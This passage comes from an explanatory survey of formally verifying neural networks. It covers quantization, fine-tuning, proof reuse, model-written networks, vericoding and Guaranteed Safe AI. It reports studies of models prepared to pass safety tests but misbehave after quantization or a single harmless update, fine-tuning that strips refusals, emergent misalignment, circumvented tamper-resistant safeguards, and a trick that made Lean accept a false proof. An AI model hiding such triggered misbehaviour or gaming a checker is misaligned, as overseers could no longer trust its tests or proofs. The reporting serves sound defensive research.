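| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |

Only the changes in the first row are individually statistically significant. Random errors had little effect on average, and reversing the real errors seemed to reverse their effect, so the pattern of rounding matters, not only its size. The evidence is less clear for Llama-3.2-3B, because the three copies with shuffled errors alone averaged nearly half the real change. The size of the effect on Qwen2.5-3B is also uncertain. When Kaya labelled a sample of the replies by hand, the estimated increase was 19.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 6 to 33.

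A developer can't detect such changes by checking general ability alone. When Kaya applied only half of the rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, the model predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as before, but its rate of complying with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points. An attacker can also prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only once someone quantizes it. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows and, at 4 bits, comparing every quantized copy with its original.

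## Fine-tuning and continued training: whether a verified property survives

The proof that Bollig's second network stays within 1 of the maximum consists of three formulas and five values, all calculated from that network's weights. Training the network a little further changes the formulas and the regions where they apply, so the worst error will no longer be exactly 0.853. It may still be below 1, but the old calculation doesn't show this, because a certificate for finished weights applies only to those exact weights.

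Guarantees that don't depend on the model's exact weights can last longer. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee for its original data survives fine-tuning on new data, because this is post-processing, which cannot weaken differential privacy. The theorem behind randomized smoothing holds for any weights, but someone has to measure the model's vote over noisy copies of each input again whenever the weights change.

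### How far the weights can move

In the simplest case, a proof can cover some changes in advance. Suppose a model computes y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where every input lies between −1 and 1. Someone has proved that y never exceeds 0.7, and the property required is only y ≤ 1, so there is a margin of 0.3. If fine-tuning changes each weight wᵢ by dᵢ, the output changes by

|d₁x₁ + … + dₙxₙ| ≤ |d₁| + … + |dₙ|.

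Any change to the weights whose absolute values add up to less than 0.3 therefore keeps the property, whatever data or algorithm produced the change. For example, the weights (0.5, −0.2) give a largest output of 0.7. Fine-tuning them to (0.6, −0.35) changes them by a total of 0.25 and raises the largest output to 0.95.

This limit is exact in the worst direction. The weights (0.65, −0.36) differ from the original ones by 0.31 in total, and the output can reach 1.01. In other directions the limit is stricter than necessary. For example, shrinking both weights to zero is a total change of 0.7, yet it makes the property hold by a wider margin. The 0.3 is also a total across all the weights, so in a model with a million of them, each could move by only 0.0000003 on average.

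The same argument works for a deeper network if fine-tuning changes only the last layer. The values entering that layer take the place of the inputs. The network 0.63u + 0.36v from the discussion of quantization stays at least 0.04 below 1.3, and u + v never exceeds 2, so each of its two output weights can move by up to 0.02 without the output exceeding 1.3. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version, in which the permitted change is roughly the proved margin divided by the largest size of the values entering the last layer.

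Changes in earlier layers use up the margin much faster. Suppose each neuron adds up 100 values with weights of +0.1 or −0.1, and a change in an earlier layer has altered each value by up to e. The sum can then change by up to 100 × 0.1 × e = 10e. A proof has to allow for this worst case, as with the unexplained noise in the largest-number models, even though errors with random signs would mostly cancel. After four such layers, it has to allow for a change of 10,000e. ReLU doesn't reduce this bound, because a neuron that is on passes a change along at full size.

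### Proving a whole region of weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, try to find the largest region of weights in which a property holds. In their experiments the property is a minimum accuracy on the task that the model has already learned. A region T qualifies if

for all weights θ in T, the error rate of the model with weights θ is at most δ.

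Their program gives each weight its own range and uses bound propagation with fixed inputs and uncertain weights, the reverse of the usual setup. Gradient ascent widens the ranges while a penalty keeps the guaranteed error rate near or below δ, and a final calculation certifies the result. The developer can then fine-tune on any data with any algorithm. Afterwards, the program moves every weight that has left its range back to the nearest endpoint. The certificate also needs a statistical allowance, as in ordinary held-out testing, because the error rate concerns new examples and the program can check only a finite number.

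The guarantee covers only the old task. A region that contained only the original weights would satisfy the definition but prevent all learning. Even a large region may be of little use. In tests on handwritten digits, the program kept enlarging the region by allowing more change in weights that hardly affected the output, while allowing almost none in the important ones. Regions saved early in the search left more room to learn the next task.

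Knowing the next task in advance helped a great deal. In one experiment, a network that had learned one pair of digits had to learn a second pair without leaving its region, and its accuracy on the second pair was only 20 per cent. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then used some examples of the second pair to identify the 17.5 per cent of weights needed to learn it, and froze the rest in advance. Accuracy on the second pair rose to 73 per cent on average, though it varied widely between runs.

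The tests with language models are narrower because only the weights of a single linear layer were certified. That layer sorted texts into categories, such as hateful or not, using numerical summaries from existing language models whose own weights stayed fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds get looser as networks get deeper and wider, and that the early layers of a deep network may end up effectively frozen.

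### Two models that pass the same tests

Without a proved margin, a developer might hope that a model which behaves well now will still behave well after a small, harmless update. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, show that its present behaviour cannot establish this. They start from a set O of forbidden pairs, each consisting of an input and an output that the model must not give for it. They then define two properties:

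- A model is statically aligned if it produces none of the pairs in O.
- It is aligned after updates on a data set V if it still produces none of them after one step of gradient descent on V, whatever the step size.

Their theorem holds for every non-empty O and V, except in some degenerate cases. The first property does not imply the second, and no black-box test can certify the second, even with unlimited queries.

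A model with two weights, f(x) = w₂w₁x, shows why. The weights w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 and the weights w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 both give f(x) = x, so every test gives the same result on both. Now train each model for one step on the input 1 with the correct answer 2, using the squared error and a learning rate of 0.001. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight:

| | Weights before | Weights after | Output for x = 1 |
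|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 and 1 | 1.002 and 1.002 | 1.004 |
| Second model | 10 and 0.1 | 10.0002 and 0.12 | 1.200 |

The second model's output changes about 50 times as much. If the specification requires the output to stay below 1.1 for inputs between 0 and 1, both models satisfy it before the update, but only the first does afterwards. Bakman and colleagues do the same in their proof with matrices in the last layer of a larger network.

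The second definition is demanding because it allows any step size. The first model would also exceed 1.1 with a learning rate of 0.025. The two models differ in the smallest step that would push them past 1.1.

The theorem also limits what ordinary certificates can show. A proof that "the output is below 1.1" cannot distinguish the two models, because they compute the same function. A proof over a region of weights does distinguish them, because both weights can move by nearly 0.05 in the first model before the property fails, but by just under 0.01 in the second. Anyone who has the weights can also apply the planned update to a copy and test it, though the result covers only that update. This option makes the problem easier than the cryptographic backdoors described earlier.

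Bakman and colleagues then tested real language models. They compared the ordinary Llama-3.2-3B with versions they had prepared to pass the usual tests but fail after a single update step on harmless data. The figures are percentages.

| | Before | After a step on Alpaca (general instructions) | After a step on Dolly (general instructions) | After a step on GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
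| Safe replies to AdvBench's harmful requests, ordinary model | 97.5 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| The same, prepared model | 95.4 | 8.5 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Correct answers to trivia questions, ordinary model | 58.8 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 57.8 |
| The same, prepared model | 54.9 | 6.2 | 52.6 | 54.9 |

A prepared version of another model, Mistral-7B, went from 94.8 to 4.4 per cent on AdvBench. In a third test, the prepared Llama output none of a set of facts it was supposed to have unlearned, but after one step on Alpaca or Dolly it output all of them. The step on mathematics had little effect in any of the tests, so the trigger was not completely general. The amount of hidden behaviour a model could hold grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights the researchers could adjust, as a second theorem had predicted.

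These results show that such models can exist. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that they commonly arise in normal training, and the ordinary models in their experiments hardly changed. They think milder forms might occur naturally, such as misalignment that appears only after many harmless updates. They also note that the prepared language models, unlike the ones in the proof, were not exactly equivalent to ordinary models, so a broad enough test might have exposed them.

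### What ordinary fine-tuning does

Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and researchers have known since 2023 that it can remove safety behaviour. Bakman and colleagues summarise the evidence. Qi and colleagues (2023) showed that a few harmful examples were enough to remove a chat model's refusals, and that harmless data could also weaken them. Xie and colleagues (2025) found that overtraining on as few as ten harmless examples could have the same effect. Betley and colleagues (2026) described emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In their best-known example, a model that had learned to write insecure code without saying so also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

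Because of emergent misalignment, rechecking only the properties that concern programming is not enough after an update on programming data. The update could change behaviour on any subject, so the developer has to recheck the whole specification.

Some safety behaviours survive further training longer than others. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (November 2026), Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues proposed that stock refusals are fragile because they have little to do with the request. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with the same five words. Models learned a fixed refusal in roughly 100 training steps, about as quickly as they learned a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject. The researchers suggest that a response learned this way is easy to overwrite.

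To test this, they trained some models to give a fixed refusal and others to explain what was harmful about each request. They then fine-tuned all of them on harmless data. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench requests that received a harmful reply.

| Safety data | Fixed refusal, before further training | Fixed refusal, after | Explanation, before further training | Explanation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
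| Do Not Answer (Qwen2.5-7B) | 49.3 | 74.8 | 28.8 | 58.7 |
| SorryBench (Mistral-7B) | 23.9 | 86.5 | 10.5 | 70.1 |
| BeaverTails | 41.9 | 79.8 | 35.1 | 60.6 |

The models that gave explanations ended up safer in all three cases, but part of the difference was there from the start. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful replies rose more with explanations (30 percentage points) than with fixed refusals (26). By the end, all the models gave harmful replies to most requests. These were base models with a modest amount of safety training, so the percentages may not apply to commercial chatbots.

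*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a few optimiser steps after ordinary safety training. These steps measure the loss at randomly disturbed weights and move towards weights where such disturbances do less harm. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about the loss, a single step reduces the average damage from random noise. This guarantee is weaker than a margin, which covers the worst change of a given size. Fine-tuning also differs from random noise because it moves all the weights in a direction determined by the new data.

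Other researchers have tried to make safeguards resistant to deliberate tampering. This matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can fine-tune them. Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) trained models against simulated attempts to fine-tune the safeguards away, and other groups developed defences on different principles. According to Bakman and colleagues, Qi and colleagues (2025) then re-examined several such defences and got around them with attacks adapted to each one. None of the defences came with a theorem about all possible fine-tuning. They had only been shown to resist particular attacks, so an untested attack could still succeed.

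### Reusing an old proof

When a property might not survive an update, the developer can prove it again for the new network. The new network usually behaves much like the old one, so the old proof should help somewhat.

A branch-and-bound proof produces a tree of cases, with the original problem at the top and the cases that needed no further splitting at the bottom. IVAN, a tool by Ugare and colleagues, reuses this tree when the weights change. It starts from the bottom cases and recomputes their bounds with the new weights. If the new bounds don't prove a case, IVAN splits it further. The result is a complete proof about the new network, and the old tree affects only how long the proof takes to find.

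Starting from the bottom cases of the tree saves less than half of the bound calculations, because a tree with m bottom cases has only m − 1 cases above them. In a small example from the paper, the count falls from 9 to 5. Removing splits that helped little the first time and trying the useful ones earlier saves more, reducing the count in the example to 3. In the best case, on a digit classifier, this shrank a tree of 345 cases to 28 and cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

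The average speedup was smaller, at 2.4 times on image classifiers and 3.8 times on the ACAS Xu networks. Speedups also depended on how far the weights had moved. The table gives the range of speedups over five image classifiers, where a figure below 1 means reuse was slower than starting again.

| Change to the weights | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Rounding to 16 bits | 1.87 to 4.43 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 1.25 to 2.02 |
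| Random change of 2% to every weight | 1.29 to 1.97 |
| Random change of 5% to every weight | 0.57 to 1.57 |
| Random change of 10% to every weight | 0.57 to 1.05 |

With changes of 10 per cent, reuse was slower on four of the five networks. Ugare and colleagues did not test fine-tuned networks, but they argue that fine-tuning usually alters a network less than even a 2 per cent change to every weight. This seems plausible for light fine-tuning but less so for long training on a new task.

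A newer tool, Olive, first checks the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested it on 1,445 problems with pruned and quantized networks in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*. Olive was clearly faster than IVAN when the property had become false, and did about as well when it was still true.

Much of the other work on reuse keeps the network fixed and changes what is checked about it. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) record combinations of neuron states that cannot occur together, such as "neuron 3 is on and neuron 7 is off". The verifier can then skip these combinations when it checks a smaller input region of the same network, which made verification up to 1.9 times faster. The recorded combinations are no longer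 reliable after a weight change, because the new weights may allow a combination that the old ones ruled out.

Another method reuses results from the middle of a network. Suppose a verifier has proved that the final answer is right whenever the values at layer 3 lie in a certain box. For any later question about that network, the verifier first computes the ranges only up to layer 3. If they fit inside the box, the proof is finished. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced such boxes, called templates, for related questions about one network. Ugare and colleagues extended the idea to altered networks in 2022, though only for incomplete verifiers and certain kinds of input change, such as a patch covering part of an image.

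The speedup from templates is limited by how many questions match a template and how many layers remain after the match. If a network has seven layers and 80 per cent of the questions match a template at layer 3, the verifier avoids 80 per cent of the work in the last four layers. That is 46 per cent of the total work, so the speedup is at most 1.84 times, before counting the time needed to make and check the templates.

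*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, August 2026) examined when templates match. A template that covers many questions must leave a neuron undecided if it is undecided in any of them, and each undecided neuron makes the bounds looser. If the undecided neurons differ from question to question, the template becomes too loose to prove anything.

This happened often in their tests, which asked whether changing any three pixels could alter a classifier's answer. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, no question matched a template. The earlier method for using templates made verification up to 1.91 times faster on some networks and up to 14 per cent slower on others. Das and colleagues wrote a program that tries a small sample of questions, then decides whether and where to use templates. On average, it was 1.13 times faster than the earlier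 method. All these tests used unchanged networks. If the weights changed, the templates would also have to be proved again.

### Proving again after every update

It is already practical to prove a property of a small control network again after each update, even if the network is retrained every week. In Ugare and colleagues' tests on ACAS Xu networks with weights rounded to 16 bits, the harder problems took 305 seconds in total to verify from scratch and 32 seconds when the verifier reused work from the original network's proof.

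The rule is slow to follow for image classifiers. Das and colleagues' verifier needed between 48 minutes and 2.4 hours per network to check ten images without templates, even with a limit on the number of questions per image. At that rate, 10,000 test images would take one to three months on a single machine. More machines would shorten this, but on one machine, a speedup of 1.13 or even 2.4 times would still be too little for a developer who updates the model daily. On some of the networks, the verifier also failed to settle most of the questions.

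Language models usually have no initial proof to repeat. If they did, a rule requiring a new proof whenever the weights change would apply to a very large number of models. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model has different weights for each customer, and each set would need its own certificate. Some systems also adjust their weights while in use, so they would need a new proof between answers. A regulator who adopted the rule today would in effect require developers to keep the weights fixed, or to confine learning to a small part of the system that a verifier can handle.

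Certifying a region of weights in advance would avoid repeating the verification after each update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention US Food and Drug Administration guidelines that let developers of medical devices plan model updates if they can show beforehand that the updates are safe. A certified region would be evidence of that safety, at least for a property that can be written down and a network shallow enough for the bounds to be useful.

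An outsider would still have to know that the new weights lie inside the region, and the company may want to keep the weights secret. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) proposes zero-knowledge proofs for a closely related purpose. The company proves that its fine-tuned model differs from a trusted base model only within set limits, such as a maximum total change or a maximum number of changed weights. If someone had already proved that the property survives every change within those limits, the two proofs together would show that the fine-tuned model has it. Without that earlier proof, a limit on the size of the change offers little assurance, since one small step was enough to remove the prepared Llama model's refusals.

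## Networks and programs written by a model: proving the output instead of the trained weights

A language model can write the weights of a small neural network directly, without training it on any data. The model reads a plain-language description of a task, such as the rule for checking payment-card numbers, and writes a short Python program that sets every weight in a given architecture. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took 15 networks that a model had written this way and tried to prove that they always give the right answer in the single-precision arithmetic they run in. They succeeded for 12, including these six:

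| Network | Weights | Inputs the proof covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card-number checksum | 31,298 | all 10¹⁶ numbers of 16 digits | 0.1 s |
| Routing of internet addresses | 1,320 | all 2³² addresses | 23 s |
| Day of the week | 19,207 | every date from 1600 to 2399 | 8 s |
| Sudoku checker | 177,878 | all 9⁸¹ filled grids | under 1 s |
| Chess: is the king in check? | 194,618 | boards with one white king and the kings not adjacent | 63 s |
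| Shortest paths | 177 | maps of any size, for distances up to 4,096 | 2 s |

The day-of-week network gave answers that were wrong by one day until it was corrected, because the model had written one constant from memory as 4 instead of 5. Three networks have no proof of exactness. One calculates income tax and is provably within $1.90 of the right amount for incomes up to $2 million. The other two decode noisy signals and detect motion, tasks in which even the best possible method sometimes gets the answer wrong.

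### Why these proofs are short

The Luhn rule for card numbers adds up 16 numbers from 0 to 9, so the total lies between 0 and 144. In the written network, every hidden neuron in use receives this total plus its own constant. The 10¹⁶ possible card numbers therefore produce only 145 hidden-layer states, and the proof checks each state.

The Sudoku network has 243 hidden neurons, one for each of the nine digits in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. The proof confirms that the weights follow this pattern, and a counting argument completes it. The same proof would probably not work for the trained Sudoku network described earlier, because the training loss does not reward weights for following this pattern.

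Rounding is not a problem for most of these networks, because single precision represents every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly. If a neuron's weights and inputs are whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms it adds total at most 2²⁴, then no partial sum can exceed 2²⁴, whatever the order of addition, and the computer never rounds. (In the earlier example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the absolute values total more than 2²⁵.) The largest such total in the card network is 44,405. The same argument applies to multiples of a fixed binary fraction such as 1/16. Once Bhattacharjee and colleagues have checked these totals, running a network on every input in its domain amounts to a proof.

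Verification is still hard in the worst case when every weight is −1, 0 or 1, so small whole-number weights alone don't make it easy. The written networks are easy to verify because they also have a simple structure that their author chose for a reason, like Bollig's hand-written maximum network. Neural networks can therefore be easy to prove things about, and much of the difficulty with trained ones comes from how training chooses the weights.

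Bhattacharjee and colleagues also changed single weights in the written networks, and 567 of these changes made a network inexact. The certificates detected all 567, while testing on 20,000 random inputs missed 42.

### A failure known in advance

The shortest-path network works on a map of points joined by links, each with a whole-number length from 1 to 5. It gives every point v a closeness c(v), which starts at 4,096 for the source and 0 everywhere else. In each round, every point updates its closeness to

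max(c(v), the largest value of c(u) − w(u, v) among its neighbours u),

where w(u, v) is the length of the link. The network finally outputs 4,096 − c(v) as the distance from the source.

It computes the maximum of two numbers c and m as ReLU(c) + ReLU(m − c), much as Bollig's network does. A program checked this formula for all 17 million pairs of values that can occur. The rest is an induction over the rounds. A shortest path to v with at most t + 1 links either has at most t links or reaches v from a neighbour that is at most t links from the source. The maximum compares exactly these possibilities. After t rounds, therefore,

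c(v) = max(0, 4,096 − d(v)),

where d(v) is the shortest distance using at most t links. This holds for maps of any size, provided the network runs for enough rounds.

The formula also shows where the network fails. Closeness can't go below 0, so the network reports every distance above 4,096 as 4,096. On a chain of links of length 5, the point after 819 links is 4,095 from the source, which the network reports correctly. The next point is at 4,100, which the network reports as 4,096. The researchers predicted before running the network that the first error would appear at link 820, and it did.

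The network had passed every test on maps with up to 200 points, but those tests could not have found the error because no distance on such a map exceeds 199 × 5 = 995. Someone who has read the proof can treat an output of 4,096 as a warning. The proof applies only to single precision or better. In 16-bit arithmetic, the network is wrong from the first link of length 5, because 4,096 − 5 can't be represented exactly.

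To test whether the method works on new tasks, Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 30 specifications with random details and gave each to a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5. They certified 25 of the first submissions as exact, covering check-digit schemes, routing tables and calendars. The other five were tax schedules, whose weights included numbers like 0.01 that have no exact binary form. In tests at every whole dollar of income up to $2 million, these five were wrong by at most 11 cents. An open model, Qwen3.8-27B, passed 23 of the 30 under the same rules, and 25 when it could reason longer and run its code.

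The tasks were new examples of familiar kinds, and the prompt included a hint about a useful construction, so the results don't show that a model could write a network for an unfamiliar problem. The researchers have not certified a transformer.

### Programs that come with proofs

Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program is simpler for a stand-alone rule. The Luhn rule fits in a few lines of code, while the network needs 31,298 weights. A written network is useful on a chip that runs only networks, or inside a larger model that combines learned and exact parts. In most other cases, a developer could ask the language model for a program and a proof that the program is correct.

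Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, proposes to do this on a much larger scale. Developers would use their most powerful neural networks to discover algorithms and write them as ordinary software with proofs, then deploy that software instead of the networks. A person would write the specification, and a small program would check the proof. Tegmark calls this "vericoding" and says that his group is using it to verify the messaging app Signal.

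Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, measured how often language models can do it. One of their tasks is to add two binary numbers, a and b, given as lists of digits. The specification requires that every digit of the result is 0 or 1 and that

value(result) = value(a) + value(b).

A model writes the code and the proof, and a checker either accepts them or returns error messages. On most tasks, each model had five attempts.

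In September 2025, off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus have automatic solvers that fill in much of the proof, while in Lean the model has to write more of the steps. The task sets also differed somewhat, so the three rates are not strictly comparable.

Models did better when the program already existed and they only had to add the hints that Dafny needs to verify it. The success rate on this task rose from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year, but the 96 per cent figure counts a program as solved if any of the tested models solved it. The best single model reached about 89 per cent, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

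### An author nobody has to trust

A proof checker checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. If the rules are sound and the checker applies them correctly, it will accept only statements that follow from the axioms, even if a careless or dishonest model wrote the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark says a checker can be as short as 300 lines of Python, even if the program and its proof are too long for anyone to read.

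Proving the output protects against the backdoors that a dishonest trainer can hide in a network's weights. If an addition program written by the model returned a wrong sum for one secret pair of numbers, the statement "the result always equals the sum" would be false, and the model could not prove it.

The protection covers only the properties in the specification. Without its second condition, the specification for addition would accept a program that always returns 0. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications with similarly trivial solutions. A language model had dropped a condition when translating some of them, and the others were incomplete as people first wrote them. Even the full specification of addition doesn't limit the running time, so a program that meets it could be too slow to use. In encryption software, a similar omission could allow timing attacks like those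 on AES.

The checker can also have faults. Lean has a small core, the kernel, that checks each logical step. A proof can bypass part of this checking with a command called native_decide, which runs a calculation as compiled code and accepts the result. For one text-handling function, the compiled code could return a whole text where the function's definition gives an empty one. The security company Trail of Bits used this mismatch to make Lean accept a proof that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the company could then add a very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, described in its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

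The problem was not in the kernel, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days. Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem, and the list for the bogus proof included an extra assumption about the compiled calculation. Anyone who accepts a proof from an untrusted author should therefore check that list and preferably run a second, independent checker.

### The falling cost of proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after a reviewer found a serious gap in an earlier version. Mathematicians began a joint project in 2024 to write the proof in Lean and expected it to take years.

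In August 2026, a team of Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the proof is 13 million lines long and took about six billion output tokens. The accompanying timeline, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, reports that people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. Before the agents tried to prove an intermediate statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, which caught several false statements early.

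The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and two independent programs checked it. One of them also confirmed that the theorem's statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. A reader who trusts the checkers needs to understand only that one-line statement and the definitions behind it, not the other 13 million lines.

The classification of finite simple groups shows even more clearly how quickly the work needed to formalise a proof has fallen. The classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically, and its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. One part, the Feit–Thompson theorem, had taken 15 people six years to formalise. Han (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that a Chinese-led team used AI to formalise that theorem and three later ones in about seven months of 2026. In October,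 the company Axiom Math announced a complete formal proof of the classification, about 43.1 million lines long, which its staff had produced by directing dozens of agents for 24 days.

The work also exposed mistakes in the published proof. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes most as minor, such as typing errors and missing conditions, but 34 required more substantial changes.

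These projects used far more computation than the five attempts per task in the 2025 tests, so they don't provide a new success rate for verified software. But models had done worst in Lean, and a year later they were writing the longest Lean proofs in existence. Such work may not have to be expensive. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes) in three days.

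Making proofs easier to produce will probably help more with software than with trained networks. A model that writes a program can design it so that a proof exists, and change the program if it can't complete the proof. It doesn't have this freedom when the weights are already trained. For most software, though, someone still has to write the specification, whereas mathematicians agreed long ago on what Fermat's Last Theorem states.

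### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to use proofs to control what AI systems do in the physical world. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general framework for this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable.
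- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The vancomycin controller is a small example. Its world model is the formula for how the drug enters and leaves the blood, its specification is the limit on the drug's concentration, and its verifier is Marabou and Rocq together.

For more complicated systems, the proof often needs a certificate of its own. Suppose the world model takes each state x to the next state F(x). A barrier function b gives every state a number such that

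- b(x) ≤ 0 for every possible starting state,
- if b(x) ≤ 0, then b(F(x)) ≤ 0, and
- b(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.

The first two conditions keep b at or below 0 forever, so the system can never reach an unsafe state. In the vancomycin example, b is the concentration minus its limit.

Nobody has to trust the source of b, because a verifier can check the three conditions. Even a trained neural network can serve as b, but checking the conditions then means proving a property of trained weights, which limits how large the network can be.

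Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The programme began in 2024 with the aims of showing that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees and building agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals.

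In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI for its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that they would probably soon have most of the required abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the competition to software tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

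Ammann acknowledged in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely. The programme, which Ammann now directs, is due to end in late 2027 and concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. As a demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. This goal is more modest than proving an AI system safe, but more achievable, because a firewall is a program whose specification people can write down.

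### Does the model match the world?

A proof about a world model is only as useful as the model is accurate. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only shifts the safety problem to showing that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on asking directly what could go wrong.

Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed requiring proof that any DNA a machine makes is safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds objects that such a proof is far beyond present science because biologists don't know what much of human RNA does. Other critics similarly argue that predicting how a new virus would affect a human body would require a far more detailed simulation than anyone can build, and data that nobody has.

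Supporters reply that many useful guarantees are much narrower. A manufacturer might prove that a machine never makes a sequence on a list of known pathogens, or that nobody can use it without the right password. These guarantees concern the machine's software, so proving them doesn't require a model of the human body. This is a good reply to the claim that proofs are useless here, but it gives up the original promise, since the machine could still make a harmful sequence that is missing from the list.

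Another objection is that the proof may not describe the actual machine. A buyer can check a proof about a design, but can't easily check that the machine in front of them has the same chips and software. Someone using a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect the machine at all. Ammann recognises this problem and suggests that cryptographic methods such as zero-knowledge proofs could help. These methods can connect a proof to a particular program, as they can connect a test score to committed weights, but they can't show that a sensor is correctly installed.

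ARIA also plans to have software compare incoming observations with the world model while a system is running, and raise an alarm if they don't fit. This could limit the damage from a wrong model if the alarm comes before the harm.

Some critics doubted that AI would help much with all this before it was too late. They accepted that AI would probably get better at writing proofs, and in 2026 it did. Their doubts were about building accurate models of biology and human behaviour. Proofs in pure mathematics provide little evidence about that, because they don't require measurements of the world.

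Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making AI itself safe. One reason is that explicit programs will not match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so people will keep using neural networks. Another is that a user can easily turn a system meant only as a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next command to a robot and carrying out that command.

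Tegmark responds to the first point by conjecturing that as networks become more intelligent, they will be able to turn a growing share of their knowledge into explicit programs. Cats can't write down any of what they know, and people can write down only a modest share. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture for a task such as recognising speech. It also doesn't address the second point, because verified code can run in a loop too. A proof prevents harm from such a loop only if the specification rules that harm out.

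### Tasks without a specification

For some tasks, the obstacle to a proof is the specification. A phone that unlocks when it sees its owner's face should accept every picture of the owner and reject every picture of anyone else, but nobody can write this requirement as a formula. The same is true of Bollig's pictures of dogs. Even if a very capable model replaced the face-recognition network with readable code, we would have no complete statement of its correctness to prove.

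A developer can still prove properties of the software around the network. For example, they might prove that the phone stays locked unless the network's score passes a threshold, and that it requires a password after five failures. These properties hold whatever the weights are. The password rule limits how many times a thief can try, but neither property guarantees that the network gives the thief's face a low score.

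Good conversation is even harder to specify. A reply should be true, relevant and kind, and should not help someone commit a crime. People can often judge a particular reply, but they disagree about some cases, and nobody has a formula that covers every conversation. Collecting examples of good and bad replies provides training data rather than a formula, so the result is again a trained network with at best a statistical guarantee.

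A verifier can prove more when a chatbot can also take actions. For example, a program between the chatbot and a bank account could provably block every payment above £100 that the customer has not confirmed. The chatbot might still persuade the customer to confirm a bad payment, and a specification that ruled this out would have to define unfair persuasion.

ARIA is funding research on how AI can help people write and examine specifications. Such tools might show a user surprising cases that a draft specification allows, or help people who disagree about acceptable risks settle on a rule. For example, a user could discover that the draft lets the chatbot send £99 many times, so the payment limit should apply to the daily total.
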